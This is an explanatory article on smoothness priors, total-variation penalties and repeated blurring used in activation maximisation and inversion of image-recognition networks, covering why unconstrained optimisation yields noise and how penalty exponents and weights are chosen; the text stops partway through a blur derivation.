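# Total-variation and blur priors in optimising images against neural networks

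## How an image is optimised against a network, and why it turns to noise

Activation maximisation and inversion are two techniques for studying an image-recognition network by constructing images. In activation maximisation, a researcher picks one part of the network and changes an image step by step until that part responds as strongly as possible. In inversion, the researcher picks a photograph and changes an image until the network encodes it the same way as the photograph. Both usually start from random noise and, without further constraint, usually end in an image that still looks like noise. Practitioners therefore add an image prior, which is any penalty, operation or restriction that makes some images easier to reach than others, whatever the network responds to. The simplest common choice is a smoothness prior, which favours small differences between neighbouring pixels. It may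 be a penalty on total variation (TV), which adds up those differences, or a blur that the researcher applies repeatedly as the image develops.

### Layers, channels and units

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across the output of the previous layer, and each filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel, showing where its pattern occurred and how strongly. Each number in the map is the activation of one unit. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examined a close relative of AlexNet, a 2012 network. This network takes in a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, and its fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 units. Channel 151 in that layer responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although the training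 data had no class for faces. The output layer has one unit for each of 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train the network.

The grids shrink from 227 to 13 because the network downsamples. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time, and a pooling layer replaces each small neighbourhood with its maximum or average. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) reports that neighbouring units in AlexNet correspond to points 4 pixels apart after the first convolution, 16 after the second pooling layer and 32 after the last. Downsampling is a leading suspected cause of the noise.

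### The two objectives and the gradient step

Write x for the image and a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit. Activation maximisation is then the problem

maximise a(x) over all images x.

The target can be one unit, the sum over a whole channel, a whole layer or a class. For a class, the usual choice is the raw score, before the softmax function converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores because an optimiser can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. They also tried probabilities and got poorer pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got poorer pictures from probabilities, but suggest that the softmax may just be hard to optimise through. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks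 via Feature Visualization*, point out that an image optimised for the raw "hartebeest" score is likely to raise the "impala" score as well, so it may not show what is particular to the class.

For inversion, write Φ(x) for the list of all activations in a layer, the layer's code for the image, and x₀ for the reference photograph. The problem becomes

minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² over all images x.

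The division makes the error relative, so 0 is a perfect match whatever the layer. Since the search starts from noise, everything the finished image has in common with the photograph must come from the code or the prior. Many images share nearly the same code, and different random starts lead to different images. The differences between these results show what the layer has discarded.

Mahendran and Vedaldi put both problems into one formula:

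minimise R(x) + C · ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀).

R is the prior, written as a penalty, and C sets the objective's weight relative to the prior. If ℓ is the relative error above, with Φ₀ the code of the photograph, the formula describes inversion. If ℓ is minus the activation of a chosen unit, it describes activation maximisation. The problem is often written as a maximisation instead, "maximise a(x) − λR(x)", where a larger λ means a stronger prior.

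To solve such a problem, the software computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the image: for each pixel and colour, how much a tiny increase would raise or lower a(x). For a 227 by 227 colour image that makes 154,587 numbers. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks, supplies them in one pass. In training it adjusts the network's weights while the images stay fixed; here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. With step sizes ε₁ and ε₂, one step is

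x ← x + ε₁ ∇a(x) − ε₂ ∇R(x).

A run takes from a few hundred steps, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments, to the 2,560 that Olah and his co-authors used. Yosinski and colleagues drop the penalty term and instead apply an operation, such as a slight blur, after each step. This scheme is more general because some useful operations are not the gradient of any penalty. *SALVE* (2025) still uses the older method, maximising an activation minus weighted TV and squared-size penalties, but its targets are features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, has extracted from the first network's activations.

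### What appears without a prior

The idea of inverting a network by gradient steps goes back to the 1980s. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They used 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images, and rescaled the image after every step to keep its norm fixed. With this constraint alone, the patterns looked interpretable even for third-layer units, and most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern. Simonyan and colleagues then applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They maximised a class score minus λ times the sum of squared pixel values, a prior that penalises extreme values but does not constrain how pixels relate to their neighbours. Yosinski and colleagues later called the results "slightly discernible".

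Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised without a prior for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Yosinski and colleagues report that such images are full of extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns, and copies of small motifs with no overall arrangement. According to Olah and colleagues, tuning the step size does not remove the static, although running the optimisation for long enough tends to reveal some of what the unit detects underneath.

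Inversion fails in the same way. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, greatly reduced the weight of their TV penalty when inverting the deep layers of an AlexNet copy. The optimised images still matched the target codes very closely but bore "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

### Spatial frequency and the spectrum of photographs

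"High-frequency" refers to spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness or colour alternates across an image. A sky that darkens slowly towards the top has low frequency, while the weave of a cloth has high frequency. The finest texture a pixel grid can hold is a one-pixel checkerboard, which alternates at every pixel. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its power spectrum shows how much each frequency contributes.

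Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so most of the power in a photograph lies at low spatial frequencies. The chapter *Spatial regularities* gives the power as proportional to 1/f^(2−η), where f is the frequency and η is a small correction. Amplitude is the square root of power, so it falls roughly as 1/f, which is why this is usually called a "1/f spectrum". Ignoring η, a wave with 100 cycles across the picture has a ten-thousandth of the power of a wave with one. Random pixel noise has equal power at every frequency. An optimisation that starts from noise therefore starts far from any photograph, and following the gradient does not necessarily produce one.

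A classifier learns from photographs, and Mahendran and Vedaldi describe its behaviour on other images as essentially "unspecified". This explains why strange images can excite a unit, but not why they so regularly contain fine, repetitive patterns.

### Where the fine patterns come from

The best-supported cause of the noise is downsampling. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 16 by 16 pixel image and a 2 by 2 filter, whose weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. The filter moves across the image at stride 2, and its outputs are summed. Its placements do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and that weight is the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixel. In every 2 by 2 block, three pixels have a gradient of 1 and the fourth has a gradient of −1, so the gradient across the whole image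 is the filter repeated every two pixels.

At stride 1, the filter would apply all four weights to every pixel away from the border, so each of those pixels would have a gradient of 2. The pattern therefore comes from the stride and doesn't depend on the image. Gradient ascent adds the pattern at every step, so after 100 steps of size 0.01, one pixel in every block of an initially uniform image is 2 units lower than its neighbours.

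The backward pass through a strided convolution is a transposed convolution, the operation that Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, blamed for checkerboards in the output of image-generating networks. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that two common ResNets, a family of deeper convolutional networks, use a convolution with a 1×1 filter and a stride of 2. This is an extreme case, because the convolution uses only a quarter of its input positions and passes gradient back only to those. Max-pooling also passes the gradient only to the position that held the maximum.

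In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in full-sized networks. They followed the gradient's spectrum through the layers of a ResNet50 and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, which points to the architecture rather than training. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the neighbourhood, the curves for the two versions clearly diverged. Herdt and colleagues changed the strided convolutions instead, training substitutes that use smooth bilinear downsampling for nearly all of those in a ResNet50. This reduced the checkerboard noise in the gradients and hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet (76.15 per cent before, 76.05 after).

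Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small changes in the image almost as well. They conclude that the high-frequency part is uninformative. This is a fair conclusion for attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a decision, but it is harder to apply to gradient ascent. Gradient ascent moves the image along these high-frequency components, and to first order this must raise the activation. The checkerboard may be an accident of architecture, but adding it to the image does excite the unit, so maximising the activation favours it.

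A different explanation starts from the first layer. Yosinski and colleagues compared the edge-detecting filters there, averaging their activations over the ImageNet validation photographs and four separately trained networks. The five lowest-frequency filters had a mean activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency filters had a mean of 5.4. The 1/f spectrum of photographs probably accounts for this difference, since they contain little fine detail for the high-frequency filters to respond to. For both kinds of filter to influence a second-layer unit equally, the unit's weights on the high-frequency filters must be about 17 times larger. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so it would send a proportionally larger gradient to the high-frequency filters, and through them to the fine detail of the image.

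The paper calls this "only one tentative explanation" and acknowledges that it assumes a unit's mean activation represents its whole distribution. The argument also depends on second-layer weights that had not been measured. The untrained network of Muzellec and colleagues suggests that the explanation is incomplete, because its gradient is still rich in high frequencies even though training has not adjusted its random weights to compensate for faint signals. Both causes may well affect a trained network.

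Erhan's early success is consistent with this explanation. Those networks were fully connected, with no strides or pooling, and the natural-image patches had been whitened, which flattens their 1/f spectrum. But the images were also tiny, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

These static-like images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Nearly the same procedure produces both. Nguyen and colleagues describe how gradient ascent from a photograph of a school bus can yield an almost unchanged picture that the network labels "ostrich", while gradient ascent from random noise yields a meaningless image that the network labels with equal confidence. A common explanation, which Yosinski and colleagues take from work by Ian Goodfellow and others, is that networks behave almost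 linearly over short distances, so changes too small to see in any one pixel can add up over 150,000 pixels if each has the right sign. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also connect the noise to adversarial examples, and attribute it to large high-frequency components in the gradient and to networks' sensitivity along those directions. This similarity is more a relationship than another cause of the static, but it does rule out treating the static as a bug in the optimiser.

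High-frequency noise also appears with newer optimisation targets. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports it when the target is a concept vector, a direction in a layer's activations that represents something like "car". *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes the same drift for features inside diffusion models, which generate images, and attributes it to the gradient's long path through many convolutional blocks. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are less well understood. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering the gradient helped less with them, and suspect a different mechanism. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody fully understood why the patterns form. Downsampling has since become a well-tested but partial explanation.

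### From no prior to real photographs

Olah and his co-authors rank the remedies by how strongly they restrict the image. An unconstrained search, at the weakest end, finds adversarial noise. The next step is to penalise high frequencies, as TV and blurring do, and the one after that is to require that the image still excite the unit when it is slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled. Learned priors are stronger still and confine the search to images resembling real ones, for instance by optimising the input of an image generator. At the strongest end, the researcher stops synthesising images and searches a dataset for the photographs that excite the unit most.

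Each step along the scale makes the pictures more realistic, but it also adds material that the network did not supply. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we cannot tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Synthesis can separate the two, because a synthesised image need not include a branch that does not increase the unit's activation. A strong learned prior may put the branch back, because birds in photographs tend to sit on one.

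Smoothness priors are relatively weak. They assume only that neighbouring pixels are alike, so any object in the finished picture, such as a bird or a branch, is unlikely to come from the prior. They also leave some problems unsolved. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) combined blurring with random shifts and rescaling, but patterns from the strided convolutions were still visible. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) found that earlier methods gave few interpretable pictures for networks more recent than VGG, a design from 2014. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects to hand-designed regularisers in general because they introduce a bias that somebody chose, and this applies to weak priors too.

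### Fit, faithfulness and legibility

Whether a prior has improved a picture depends on how the picture is judged, and "fidelity" can refer to two different standards. Mahendran and Vedaldi use it for how well an image reproduces the target code. In work on attribution, it usually means how well an explanation matches what the network relies on. An image can do very well by one standard and badly by the other, so it helps to have separate words. *Fit* is how closely the image attains the objective, measured by the activation it reaches or the inversion error that remains. *Faithfulness* is whether what the picture shows is what drives the unit on ordinary images. *Legibility* is how easily a person can say what the picture shows.

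Olah and colleagues examined a unit in the network GoogLeNet that responds mostly to the texture of fur. Its optimised image showed a pair of eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. However, when they optimised further images to differ from one another, some had no eyes at all. Photographs that strongly activated the unit confirmed that it responded mostly to fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon of a similar colour and texture. Suppose that an unconstrained run on this unit gives static with an activation of 100, while the image with the eyes reaches 60 and a plain patch of fur reaches 55. The static fits best, but it is illegible and not very faithful, since no photograph contains anything like it. The image with the eyes is highly legible but only partly faithful, because the fur matters and the eyes mostly do not. The patch of fur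 might be harder to name, but it would be the most faithful of the three.

A smoothness prior normally lowers fit, because the best image under a restriction cannot fit better than the best image without one. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured this effect for the last layer of their network, over 100 photographs. The average inversion error was 5.3 per cent with a TV weight of 0.5 and 8.5 per cent with a weight of 50. They chose 50 because the pictures were easier to interpret. A prior can also improve fit, because gradient ascent rarely finds the best image, and the prior can steer it to a better one than it would otherwise have reached. At the fourth convolutional layer, raising the weight from 0.5 to 5 reduced the error slightly, from 14.9 to 13.3 per cent.

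The network's output measures fit, and people can judge legibility by looking, but neither shows whether the picture is faithful to what drives the unit in practice. Smoothing can make it more or less faithful. If the fine pattern in an image is a by-product of strides and pooling that no photograph would contain, removing it makes the picture more faithful. But if the unit also responds to fine texture in photographs, as a fur detector might, the same blur removes what the researcher was looking for. Researchers have to compare the picture with ordinary images to find out which has happened for each unit.

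## Writing and weighting a total-variation penalty

Total variation entered image processing as a way to remove noise. Rudin, Fatemi and Osher (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, proposed searching for an image that stays close to the noisy original but has a smaller total variation. The usual smoothness penalty was the squared gradient, which rules out sharp edges, as Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009) explain in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis*. If brightness rises by h over a distance w, the gradient is h/w, and its square summed over that distance is h²/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks. Total variation sums the gradient's size without squaring it, which gives h however narrow the edge is.

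The penalty is still high for noise, because the pixel values repeatedly rise and fall. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between 0 and 12 has a total variation of 1,188, while a row with a single rise of 12 has a total variation of 12. The penalty can therefore remove the noise around an outline and leave the outline sharp.

Researchers in the 1980s had tried to protect edges by adding variables that marked where each edge ran. That made the problem non-convex, so they could seldom tell whether an algorithm had found the best image. Total variation is convex, and denoising with it has exactly one solution. This advantage disappears when the other term in the problem is a neural network, because the network makes the whole problem non-convex. In activation maximisation and inversion, the penalty still favours the same kind of image.

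### The discrete formula and its exponent

On a pixel grid, differences between neighbours take the place of the gradient. Write xᵢ,ⱼ for the value of the pixel in row i and column j. In their first paper on inversion, Mahendran and Vedaldi use the penalty

TV^β(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2), summed over all pixels.

The bracket holds the squared length of the local gradient, so raising it to the power β/2 gives that length to the power β. For a colour image, the penalty is the total of the separate sums for red, green and blue. Only β = 1 gives total variation in the strict sense, although papers often use "TV" for any β.

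Suppose a row of pixels has to rise by 12 grey levels. A single step gives a penalty of 12 at β = 1 and 144 at β = 2. Four steps of 3 also give 12 at β = 1, but only 4 × 9 = 36 at β = 2. Because the quadratic penalty is a quarter as large for the gradual rise, the optimiser softens edges wherever the objective allows. At β = 1 the penalty is the same for both rises, so the sharpness of the edge depends only on the objective.

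The areas between edges go flat at β = 1 because the penalty pulls on small differences as strongly as on large ones. The slope of |d|^β is β|d|^(β−1). At β = 2 the slope is 24 for a difference of 12 but only 0.2 for a difference of 0.1, so faint ripples are under almost no pressure and persist. At β = 1 the slope is 1 in both cases. A ripple that adds less to the objective than the penalty subtracts therefore shrinks to zero, while an edge that adds more can stay sharp.

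Chambolle and colleagues solve a simple case exactly. The data are 0 on the left half of a line and 1 on the right half, and the program minimises λ times the total variation plus the squared error. The solution is λ on the left and 1 − λ on the right. With λ = 0.1, the edge stays in place and perfectly sharp, but it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so it loses a fifth of its contrast. Once λ reaches 0.5, the line is a uniform grey.

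In one dimension, a signal denoised with a total-variation penalty either equals the noisy data or is locally constant at each point, so a noisy ramp becomes a series of steps. Kobler, Kunisch and colleagues (2020), in *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems*, attribute this "staircasing effect" to the assumption that images consist of constant patches. Later penalties reduce it by including higher derivatives, so that smooth ramps also receive a low penalty. A flat, sharply outlined patch in an image optimised at β = 1 may therefore be flat because of the penalty, even if the unit responds to gentle shading.

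### Why β = 1 produces spikes

When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted an early layer with β = 1, they found isolated sharp points in the image, which they call "spikes". These arise because the total variation of a flat shape on a flat background is its height times its perimeter, so a disc of height h and radius r has a total variation of about 2πrh. For a disc 50 grey levels high, shrinking the radius from 10 pixels to 1 reduces the total variation from about 3,140 to about 314 without reducing the disc's height.

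In denoising, every pixel has a target value, so shrinking a disc increases the squared error. Chambolle and colleagues give the exact solution for a disc of height 1 and radius R when the program minimises λ times the total variation plus half the squared error. The disc keeps its outline and loses 2λ/R of its height. With λ = 1, a disc of radius 20 loses a tenth of its height, one of radius 4 loses half, and one of radius 2 vanishes. They also prove that this method never creates an edge that was not in the data.

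That guarantee does not extend to inversion, where the data are a layer's activations and individual pixels have no target values. After strides and pooling, the activations may constrain the image mainly around a sparse grid of sample points. The image can then match the activations with the lowest penalty by keeping the required value at each sample point and shrinking the surrounding patch to a dot. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that the same artefact occurs when programs use total variation to fill in an image from scattered known pixels.

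An exponent below 1 makes the spikes worse, even though it matches photographs better, since most neighbouring pixels in a photograph differ very little and a few differ a great deal. At β = 0.5, a single step of 12 adds 3.5 to the penalty and four steps of 3 add 6.9, so the penalty is now lower for an abrupt change than for a gradual one, and it is still lower for a small perimeter than for a large one.

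To see what a larger exponent changes, take a cone-shaped bump that falls evenly from height h at its centre to zero at radius R. Its slope is h/R over an area of πR², so the penalty is roughly

π · h^β · R^(2−β).

At β = 1 the penalty is proportional to the bump's radius, so the narrowest bump has the smallest penalty. At β = 2 the penalty does not depend on the radius. On a real grid, shrinking the bump then raises the penalty a little, from about 3.1h² for a wide cone to 4h² for a single raised pixel.

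| β | Rise of 12 in one step | Rise of 12 in four steps | Cost of a cone ten times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 32 times as much |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 10 times as much |
| 1.5 | 42 | 21 | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 | 144 | 36 | the same |

The last two columns show a trade-off, because an exponent that removes the incentive to form spikes also penalises sharp edges heavily. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1.5 and β = 2 both removed the spikes but gave a blurrier image than β = 1. They illustrate this with one photograph of a spoonbill, so the comparison supports the explanation but does not establish the best exponent. They chose β = 2, although they called the results "washed out" in their first paper. For an image with important outlines, 1.5 is a reasonable value to try first.

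### The quadratic penalty as a weighting of frequencies

At β = 2 the formula is the sum of squared differences, the older penalty that total variation was meant to replace. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge in a footnote to their follow-up paper that the "TV norm" of the first paper is "actually the quadratic norm". The quadratic form does make it easy to calculate the penalty's effect on each spatial frequency.

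Consider a wave along a row of pixels, and let ω be the angle, in radians, by which it advances from one pixel to the next. At ω = π it alternates at every pixel, and at ω = π/8 it repeats every 16 pixels. In complex notation the wave is e^(iωj), so each pixel equals its left-hand neighbour multiplied by e^(iω). The difference between them is the wave multiplied by e^(iω) − 1, and the squared size of that factor is

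|e^(iω) − 1|² = 2 − 2 cos ω = 4 sin²(ω/2).

An image is a sum of two-dimensional sinusoidal waves. Apart from effects at the borders, each wave separately adds to the squared-difference penalty its power multiplied by [4 sin²(ω₁/2) + 4 sin²(ω₂/2)], where ω₁ and ω₂ are its horizontal and vertical frequencies.

Along one axis, the weight is 4 at the finest frequency, about 0.15 at π/8 (a wave that repeats every 16 pixels), and about 0.01 for a wave that repeats every 64 pixels. The one-pixel checkerboard has a weight of 8 because it alternates at the finest frequency along both axes. For equal power, stripes that alternate at every pixel are penalised 26 times as much as stripes that repeat every 16 pixels. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the static that appears in an unconstrained run and has little effect on the broad layout of the picture.

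At low frequencies the weight is close to ω², which connects the penalty to the 1/f spectrum of photographs. Chambolle and colleagues describe how a penalty can represent a prior belief about images, in which the probability of an image is proportional to e raised to minus the penalty. Under this interpretation, the quadratic penalty describes random images in which the average power of each wave falls as 1/ω², roughly as it does in photographs. It captures nothing else about photographs, including their edges, which require many waves to line up at the same place.

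However, the optimiser searches for the most probable image that also satisfies the objective, rather than drawing a typical image from this distribution. Without an objective, the most probable image is a single uniform colour. Chambolle and colleagues warn that the most probable image under a model may be a very rare one. So a picture optimised with this penalty can be much smoother than a photograph, even though the penalty matches the spectrum of photographs.

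The weight at ω = 0 is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the overall brightness or colour of the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi use a related argument to explain the large green regions in some of their inversions, which were most visible in those from the last layers of a VGG network. The penalty treats the three colour channels equally and can't favour green, so they conclude that the green probably comes from the networks. This reasoning holds for the smoothness term and also applies to other priors. If a prior's formula is symmetrical between two outcomes, the prior alone does not explain why one of them appears.

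The frequency weights also limit the step size. In plain gradient descent with step size ε and penalty coefficient λ, each step multiplies a wave of weight w by 1 − 2ελw. This shrinks fine waves more than coarse ones, which blurs the image slightly. But if ελ exceeds 1/8, the factor for the one-pixel checkerboard drops below −1, and the penalty amplifies this pattern at every step, although it is meant to suppress it. The remedy is to lower ε or λ, or to use an optimiser that adapts its step size.

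### Choosing the coefficient

The coefficient is hard to guess because the terms have unrelated units. Activations may be in the hundreds in one layer and below one in another, while the sum of squared pixel differences can reach many millions. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore scale every term to be near 1 for a satisfactory image.

They begin with the scale of the objective. For inversion, the relative error already stays between 0 and 1 near the solution. Activation maximisation has no target code, so they divide the activation by the highest value the unit reached on the ImageNet validation photographs, together with a factor for the size of the unit's receptive field.

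Next comes the typical difference between neighbouring pixels. In the first paper the optimiser works on an image x scaled to a length of about 1, and the network receives σx, where σ is the average length of a training photograph treated as one long list of numbers. The coefficient of the smoothness penalty is then

λ_V ≈ σ^β / (HW · (aB)^β).

H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels. B is the largest pixel value after subtracting the mean, usually 128, and a is the size of a typical neighbour difference as a fraction of B. The suggested example for a is 1 per cent.

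Their published settings make it possible to check this suggestion. The coefficient they give for the pixel-range penalty, 2.16 × 10⁸, implies a σ of about 19,100 for an image of 227 by 227 pixels. With a = 1 per cent, the typical difference aB is 1.28 grey levels, and at β = 2 the formula gives

λ_V ≈ 19,100² / (51,529 × 1.28²) ≈ 4,300.

They used coefficients of 0.5, 5 and 50, depending on the layer. Solving the formula for the typical difference gives about 12 grey levels for a coefficient of 50 and about 38 for a coefficient of 5. The suggested 1 per cent is therefore far too small for a quadratic penalty. Squaring the differences gives the few strong edges most of the influence on the average, even though most neighbouring pixels in a photograph differ by only a few grey levels.

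In their follow-up paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi simplify the penalty by dropping σ, leaving the pixels in their usual units, and dividing by HW · V^β, where V is the typical length of the local gradient. Their default is V = B/6.5, where B is now 80, so V is about 12.3, nearly the same as the 12 grey levels implied by the first paper's strongest setting. For a 227 by 227 image at β = 2, the coefficient on the raw sum of squares is 1/(51,529 × 12.3²), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within 10% of the first paper's coefficient.

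Anyone with a sample of photographs, preprocessed in the same way as the network's normal input, can measure V instead of assuming it. V^β is the average of the bracketed term in the TV formula, raised to β/2 and summed over the colours. With this scaling, a typical photograph has a penalty of about 1. White noise with the same overall contrast has a penalty of 4 × 6.5² = 169 under the default settings, so the early steps of a run that starts from such noise mainly smooth the image.

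Measuring V also avoids the common mistake of copying a coefficient from code that uses another pixel scale. Pixel differences are 255 times smaller on a 0 to 1 scale than on a 0 to 255 scale, so the raw penalty is 255 times smaller at β = 1 and about 65,000 times smaller at β = 2. Averaging over pixels instead of summing reduces the penalty by another factor of roughly 50,000 for an image of ordinary size.

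Once the terms are on a common scale, the only number left to tune is C, the weight of the objective relative to the priors. The default is 1, and Mahendran and Vedaldi raise it to as much as 300 when they invert shallow layers.

### Keeping pixel values in range

A smoothness penalty must be combined with a limit on the pixel values. In some networks, normalisation layers cancel any change in the image's overall contrast, so the objective does not determine the contrast. The problem is more serious in networks without such layers, where doubling the contrast roughly doubles the activations, so an optimiser can raise the activation indefinitely by increasing the contrast without changing the pattern.

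Total variation at β = 1 can't prevent this, since doubling the contrast also doubles the total variation. If the activation minus the weighted penalty is positive for some image, it is about twice as large for the same image at twice the contrast. At β = 2, doubling the contrast quadruples the penalty, so the penalty eventually exceeds the activation as contrast rises. The exception is a uniform colour, which has zero penalty at any brightness.

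Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore add the range penalty

N_α(x) = (1 / (HW · B^α)) · Σ ‖xₚ‖^α, summed over all pixels p.

Here ‖xₚ‖ is the length of the vector formed by the pixel's red, green and blue values after subtracting the mean. The default B = 80 is the typical length in photographs, which again puts the penalty near 1. The exponent α = 6 keeps the penalty small for ordinary colours and makes it rise steeply for extreme ones. Relative to a pixel of length 80, one of length 40 contributes a sixty-fourth as much, and one of length 160 contributes 64 times as much.

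They also impose a hard limit of 2B = 160 on the length, but found that pixels tended to saturate without the gradual penalty. The first paper applied the exponent to each colour value separately, which can slightly bias the colours. The later version uses the length of the whole colour vector, so that a red pixel and a green pixel of equal strength receive the same penalty.

### TV terms in recent work

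Total variation began in image restoration, where penalties learned from data have largely overtaken it, as Kobler and colleagues report. In work on neural networks it is still used, mostly as a small term among several others, and its formula varies from paper to paper.

*SALVE* uses the strict form, with β = 1 and a square root for each pixel. Its penalty on squared pixel values limits the contrast, as the range penalty does. At every step, the program also pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it randomly by up to 8, rescales and rotates it slightly, and crops it to 224 by 224. For a feature associated with golf balls, round shapes emerged from the noise first, and the final image had the dimpled texture of a golf ball. The TV term evidently did not erase that texture, but because so many priors acted together, we can't tell from the image how much the term contributed.

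The square root has infinite slope at zero, so a perfectly flat patch can make the computed gradient undefined. Programmers usually add a tiny constant under the root to avoid this.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies TV to a diffusion model's latent rather than to pixels. The latent is a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder turns into the finished image. The penalty adds the absolute horizontal and vertical differences and divides by the area. Without the square root, it penalises a diagonal edge about 1.4 times as much as a horizontal or vertical edge of the same length, so it slightly favours edges aligned with the grid.

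The paper tried several strengths for each setting, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 5, and chose between them by eye. It settled on a TV weight of 0.5 for the layer's raw channels and 0 for features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, which were "hypersensitive to smoothing". Both versions kept a range penalty with a weight of 0.5 on latent values beyond ±3, where the decoder has seen few examples. These weights come from one layer of one model and were not checked by any measurement, so they are better used as starting points than as recommendations.

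In the same tuning, the starting image mattered more than the choice of penalty. Both versions collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel tested when the optimisation did not start from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the feature strengthened.

Some recent methods give TV an even smaller role or use other priors. VITAL, which matches the statistics of real photographs, includes TV as an auxiliary term. *Probing the Probes* relies on random rotation, scaling and cropping to suppress noise in its concept images.

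## Blurring the image during optimisation and scheduling the blur

Instead of adding a penalty to the objective, a program can blur the image slightly after each gradient step. Yosinski and colleagues write this procedure as

x ← r(x + ε ∇a(x)),

where ε is the step size and r is any operation that makes the image a little more regular. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights follow a bell curve, and the standard deviation of that curve, in pixels, is the blur width σ. Because blurring takes more computation than their other operations, Yosinski and colleagues added a second setting, the blur interval, which is the number of gradient steps between one blur and the next.

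They combined blurring with three other operations. Decay multiplies every pixel value by slightly less than 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture. The second operation sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, and the third does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They added these two because the gradient is rarely zero, so even pixels far from the main object slowly acquire some pattern. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would take a separate pass through the network for each of the 51,529 pixels, so the program estimates it by multiplying the pixel's values by their gradients.

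### Four settings chosen from 300

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of these settings, looked at the pictures, and kept four combinations that complemented each other. They show nine pictures from each combination for the "gorilla" output.

| Decay per step | Blur | Pixels set to zero | Gorilla pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | σ = 0.5, every 4 steps | the 50% with the smallest values | a sparse set of important regions |
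| 30% | none | the 20% with the smallest values | high-frequency patterns |
| 0.01% | σ = 1, every 4 steps | none | low-frequency patterns |
| none | σ = 0.5, every 4 steps | the 90% that contribute least | at most a tenth of the pixels, so a sparse outline |

They thought the combination with the widest blur was the best single choice and used it for most of their other pictures, but they recommended looking at all four together. Because they chose by eye, they selected for legibility and did not test faithfulness.

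One would expect 30 per cent decay without blur to produce these high-frequency pictures. If the gradient is constant, the image stops growing at 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 times the size of one step, and two-thirds of it comes from the latest three steps. It therefore closely resembles the raw gradient, including its fine detail.

When they varied one operation at a time, too much decay made the optimisation fail and too much clipping made the pictures harder to interpret. They report no such failure for blur, although a wide enough blur would erase any picture.

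### What repeated blurring does to each frequency

A Gaussian blur shrinks each wave in an image without changing its frequency. If ω is again the angle by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next, one blur multiplies the wave's height by

G = exp(−σ²ω²/2).

With σ = 1, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels (ω = π/8) keep 93 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that alternate every pixel (ω = π) keep 0.7 per cent. For a diagonal wave, ω² is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical frequencies.

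Blurring n times multiplies the wave by Gⁿ = exp(−nσ²ω²/2), the factor for a single blur of width σ√n. Four blurs of width 1 therefore equal one blur of width 2. Yosinski and colleagues rely on this when they blur only every fourth step, arguing that the result will be similar even though the image changes slightly between blurs.

During optimisation, the gradient replaces some of what the blur removes. Suppose that the gradient is constant and that each step adds an amount s to a wave whose current height is u. After the step and the blur, the height is G(u + s). The wave stops growing when this equals u, which gives

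u/s = G/(1 − G) = 1/(exp(σ²ω²/2) − 1).

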